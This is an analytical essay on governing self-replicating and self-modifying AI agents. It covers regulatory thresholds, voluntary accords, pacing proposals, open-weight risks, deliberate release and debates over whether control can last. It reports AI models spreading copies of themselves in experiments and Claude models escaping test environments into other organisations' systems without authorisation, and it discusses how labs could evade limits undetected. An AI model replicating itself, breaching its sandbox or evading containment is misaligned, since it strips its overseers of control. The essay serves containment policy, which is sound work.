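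These duties may miss small models that can replicate. The Act presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. A common estimate of training operations is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. For a model with 27 billion parameters and 30 trillion tokens, this gives

6 × 27 × 10⁹ × 30 × 10¹² ≈ 4.9 × 10²⁴,

or about half the threshold. Qwen3.6-27B, which spread through four countries in Palisade's experiment, has that many parameters, although the token count here is only illustrative. The Commission can designate smaller models individually, but it has to notice them first.

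California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

At the federal level, six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. They promised internal controls, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the passage most relevant to containment, which commits the companies to ensuring that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". This covers an agent that breaks into a computer to copy itself, but it may not cover one that rents a server. It also leaves agents free to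 rewrite their own tools.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), it has no penalties and does not settle who chooses the auditors. The signatories did accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" (quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*).

One bill in Congress would go much further. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, which Casar describes as "AI too powerful for humans to control". A ban based on how powerful an AI is would probably not cover a program with modest abilities that spreads well, although such a program could also be hard to control.

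Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a different kind of law in November 2026. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement", meaning an AI building its successor without people. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, the proposal would bar a developer from using a much more capable new model to advance the next frontier models for an initial 60 to 90 days, except in safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait, and regulators could block training runs, releases or internal uses that posed an unacceptable risk.

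Anthropic has adopted a voluntary wait of 14 days, which could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). During the wait, it will not apply a new frontier model to "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". Häggström (2026) quotes this commitment in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* and considers it hopelessly inadequate. Häggström assumes that six more generations of Claude might reach a dangerous level of capability. Six waits of 14 days would then add at most 84 days, while six waits of 90 days would add as much as a year and a half.

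A wait limits how many generations of models can be produced in a year. If each model needed 30 days to help produce the next, there could be about twelve generations a year without a wait, eight with a 14-day wait and three with a 90-day wait. The wait doesn't limit how much each generation may change. It also applies only to new models, so it would probably not have affected the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose model was frozen.

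| Rule | What it restricts | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing statement | Copying, self-improvement and building comparable systems | Nobody |
| China's framework | Nothing directly; it identifies self-replication as a risk | Nobody, as guidance |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Unmanaged systemic risk, with a duty to report serious incidents | The European Commission |
| California's SB 53 | Mainly reporting and published safety plans | The state attorney general |
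| White House Accord | Unintended access to other systems, with internal and outside audits | The companies themselves |
| Casar and Sanders's bill | AI beyond human control | Nobody unless it becomes law |
| Amodei's proposed wait | The pace at which frontier models help build successors | A regulator, if Congress creates the power |

None of the binding rules in the table caps evolvability or bans replication outright. The EU's rule comes closest to being useful, because the Commission could treat an unmanaged risk of replication as a breach.

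### One laboratory with its own agents

A single laboratory can enforce a limit better than anyone else because it owns the computers and issues the credentials. It can detect a breach by comparing versions of an agent and reading launch records, and stop one by cancelling the lineage's credentials. The main doubt is whether it would enforce the limit when a less limited agent would be more useful.

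Laboratories can also fail to contain their models even when they want to. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI disclosed similar incidents. The laboratories did, however, find and report these failures.

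Independent evaluators embedded in a laboratory could check it from the inside, with access similar to an employee's. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* describes Amodei's plan for them to verify safety practices, report incidents and examine training as well as finished models. They could notice that a company had quietly let its agents edit a file that was supposed to stay fixed, which a test of the finished model might miss.

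Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to the idea. However, Zvi Mowshowitz observes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that laboratories have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. He also doubts that a law could specify a risk report that an unwilling company couldn't easily game.

Evolvable agents are more useful, but a laboratory could still accept some limits. Fixed selection rules and regular reviews sacrifice much less performance than a complete freeze. Liability for the harm its agents cause could make the remaining loss worthwhile to a company. Amodei wants companies to be liable when they fail to exercise reasonable care, even if they have complied with every AI regulation.

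Liability works less well against rare disasters. Suppose removing a limit would earn a company $500 million but carry a 1 in 500 chance of causing $300 billion in damage. The expected damage is $600 million, so a company that had to pay for all of it would keep the limit. But a company with only $100 billion to lose faces an expected loss of $200 million, so it would gain on average by removing the limit. Courts would also need evidence that the harmful agent descended from the company's own, which is a good reason to require signed variants and lineage records. Mowshowitz supports liability but agrees with Amodei that it cannot replace regulation.

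The fifth premise is therefore plausible for a single laboratory if outsiders can inspect the laboratory and someone other than its management can order it to stop.

### Several competing laboratories

Competition gives each laboratory a reason to break a limit before its rivals do. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic considers how laboratories might verify a shared pause and warns that "the incentive to defect quietly is enormous". Training runs are easier to hide than missile silos, and their inputs have many ordinary uses. One laboratory could pause immediately on its own, but this might mainly put another in the lead.

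A limit on evolvability would be even harder to verify than a pause in training. A large training run needs thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. A laboratory can evolve a scaffold around a frozen model with far less of both, and from outside the work looks like ordinary use of the model. Evaluators embedded in the laboratory could detect it, but inspectors relying on satellite images or electricity records probably could not.

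Penalties have to be large enough to offset the chance of escaping detection. Suppose a limit became legally binding in the EU and a laboratory with a yearly turnover of €50 billion could gain €1 billion by breaking it in secret. The maximum fine, 3 per cent of turnover, would be €1.5 billion. If inspectors had an even chance of discovering the breach, the expected fine would be €750 million, which is less than the gain. The fine alone would deter the laboratory only if the chance of discovery were higher than two in three. Losing access to the European market could be a much stronger threat.

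Amodei also hopes that good practices will spread through competition for staff. New recruits at Anthropic tell the companies they turned down which safety practice influenced them, and those companies then often take an interest in it. This may well help spread practices that job candidates can see, but it is less promising for a limit on how internal agents change, because a competitor could announce the limit and then ignore it.

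Laboratories may also need permission to cooperate. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* mentions Amodei's suggestion that governments grant limited exemptions from antitrust law, which normally restricts agreements between competitors. Coordination across borders is even harder, because a government could secretly let its own companies continue. Goldstein's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (2026) argues that a global pause is not feasible without both Beijing's cooperation and control of the chip supply chain.

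The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. Amodei supports three bills in Congress that would tighten controls on chips. Such controls could slow a laboratory that wanted to train large models outside an agreement, but they would do little to stop one that already had enough chips to evolve its agents' scaffolds.

According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Trump rejected Amodei's first call for a slowdown, in September, with the words "whoever wins AI wins", and China's *Global Times* described it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. These reactions concerned the pace of AI progress as a whole. A narrower agreement against agents that copy themselves outside anyone's control might be easier to reach, because no government or company gains a lead by losing control of its agents.

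One defector is enough to break a global limit, but partial compliance would still reduce the danger. If five laboratories each had an independent 2 per cent chance per year of losing control of a lineage, the chance that at least one would do so in a given year would be about 9.6 per cent. If four of them eliminated their risk, the chance would fall to 2 per cent. The benefit would be smaller if the fifth laboratory used the others' restraint to move ahead and took greater risks, and it would disappear if that laboratory's own risk rose to 9.6 per cent.

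### Anyone with an open-weight model

Developers of an open-weight model lose control of it when they publish it. A user can remove its safeguards, connect it to a new scaffold and let the resulting agent rewrite itself on a private computer, where nobody else can inspect a launch record or cancel a key. The last reliable chance to enforce a limit is before release, when the developer or a regulator can test whether the model, in a good scaffold, can set up a working successor elsewhere.

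A rule for future releases would not recall models that are already public. These include Qwen3.6-27B and GLM-5.2, which have both gone through a full copying cycle in experiments. Amodei's proposed law would also apply only to frontier companies, so it would not cover someone who downloaded a smaller model and bred agents from it.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry see open weights as a reason to doubt that people will keep control of selection. In a passage Boudry quotes, they point out that with open weights "copying and modification are cheap, and many selectors (users, hobbyists, competitors) shape fitness". They think the result resembles ecology more than husbandry. Even if companies select for docility, a social media platform might later select for engagement, and an attacker might select for offensive ability.

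Boudry replies that many breeders with different preferences are still breeders. Thousands of medieval farmers and dog owners bred crops and dogs with no central programme and often no conscious plan. Because they wanted different things, dogs developed in many directions instead of becoming one aggressive type. If someone breeds an agent for fraud, the harm comes from that person's intentions, not from blind evolution.

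This is a fair reply to the claim that decentralised breeding already amounts to uncontrolled evolution, but it is much less reassuring about enforcement, which has to deal with the most dangerous breeder instead of the average one. Even if each user is very unlikely to produce an agent that can spread without help, with enough users one of them probably will. Diversity could also make an escape worse, because if people had produced hundreds of kinds of agent, selection outside their control would have more variants to act on.

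Control of computing power weakens the claim that copying is easy, but mostly for large models. A person can copy GLM-5.2's parameters without having a computer that can run them. Companies that rent out suitable servers could ask customers to identify themselves, watch for agents that open further accounts, and suspend those agents. But a small model like the one in Guan and colleagues' worm runs on a single graphics processor, which many people already own, and even weaker hardware may eventually be enough.

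Liability would also constrain only some of these users. A business that sells a self-modifying agent has customers, assets and a reputation, but an anonymous hobbyist may have none of these. Courts could hold the original developer responsible for releasing a model it knew could replicate, but the developer could answer that someone else wrote the scaffold and removed the safeguards. Once a model is in circulation, a limit can't in practice be enforced on every user. It is more realistic to restrict what their agents can access.

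### Deliberate release

Someone who wants an agent to spread will not register it, limit its offspring or submit it for testing. The agent can usually be detected only once it uses something that belongs to someone else. A model provider might notice one API key being used from hundreds of IP addresses, a hosting company might see accounts that pay for one another, and the owner of a hijacked device might notice it running slowly.

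Boudry, who supports a ban on self-replicating agents, expects someone to release one eventually, by accident or through malice. Laws against computer intrusion already cover agents that break into machines. Robert Morris, whose worm spread across the early Internet in 1988, was the first person a US jury convicted under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but the conviction came more than a year after the damage. A specific ban would also cover agents that rent their computers lawfully and would let police act before an intrusion, but it would deter only people who fear being identified.

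Better device security does not depend on finding the culprit. Suppose each copy of an agent tries 40 machines before someone removes it, and 4 per cent of machines are vulnerable. The mean offspring number is then

m = 40 × 0.04 = 1.6,

so the lineage can grow. If owners repaired half the vulnerable machines, m would fall to 0.8 and the lineage would eventually die out. The share they must repair to bring m down to one is 1 − 1/1.6, or 37.5 per cent, by the same reasoning that gives the level of vaccination needed to stop an epidemic. Security therefore doesn't have to be perfect to contain a release.

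It needs a margin, because a variant that tried 80 machines instead of 40 would raise m back to 1.6. Repairs would also have to reach devices before agents learned to exploit newly published flaws, and many household devices never receive repairs.

The claim that nobody can undo a release is partly right, because anyone who had kept the files could restart the lineage even after defenders removed every running copy. But restarting it would not restore the conditions that first let it spread, since defenders would know its methods and might have repaired the flaws it used. Boudry's comparison with malware is most useful here, because old computer viruses survive in archives but are no longer a serious threat.

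How much harm happens in the meantime is uncertain. In September Amodei warned that within six to twelve months misaligned agents might create persistent botnets and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. He knows the technology closely, but this is a forecast, and no release has yet caused damage on that scale. The fifth premise fails as a claim about obedience when release is deliberate, but defenders may still be able to keep a released lineage small.

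### Whether any control can last

Remmelt Ellen, drawing on the philosopher Forrest Landry's work, makes the stronger claim that no method could keep a self-sufficient artificial system safe for people indefinitely. Such a system would run the mines, factories and power stations needed to replace its own parts. *The convergent dynamic we missed* calls the central mechanism substrate-needs convergence. Under this mechanism, selection favours whatever effects help the system's components keep existing, whether or not any agent intends those effects.

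Ellen's argument begins with variation, which arises as worn parts are replaced with slightly different ones and the system keeps learning new code. Variants that happen to help maintain or rebuild themselves become more common. Machines can work in temperatures and chemical conditions that would kill people, and making them requires extreme heat. Ellen concludes that, over time, selection would push the environment towards conditions that suit machines and away from those people need.

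A controller would have to detect and correct these effects. In *The control problem unsolved or unsolvable*, Ellen argues that this is impossible because monitoring the effects of one piece of code takes many other pieces, which have side effects of their own. A small effect may also grow before it is corrected. A more capable system would not help, because the possible interactions between its parts would increase faster than its ability to track them.

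A commenter on the post objects that a well-aligned AI in sole control would foresee this danger and choose to prevent it. The commenter says it could design a successor with such good error correction that its copies would practically never become corrupted. Ellen replies that error correction works for stored data because comparing the data with the original reveals a flipped bit, but no reference copy can show whether a new circuit's effects on the world are harmful.

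Ellen is right that a perfect copy of the code would not be enough, since language-model agents already change their behaviour through their notes. But control doesn't always require tracking every cause. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees without tracking individual air molecules. Many of the harms Ellen predicts, such as rising temperatures or toxic air, are easy to measure. A controller could respond to those measurements without identifying which components caused the change.

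Weak selection might take so long to overcome a good controller that the danger would not matter in practice. To rule this out, Ellen would need to show that harmful variants reproduce faster than a controller can remove them, but the post contains no formal proof. It compares the search for lasting control to the search for a perpetual motion machine, but the laws of thermodynamics rule out perpetual motion, and nobody has derived a comparable law against control.

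Ellen places the burden of proof on those who say that control is possible, and suggests spending a few million dollars to investigate whether it is impossible. Both are reasonable demands of anyone who plans to build a self-sufficient system. They are less relevant to present agents, which depend on people for chips, electricity and repairs. As long as that dependence lasts, people can shut down a data centre without predicting everything its agents might do.
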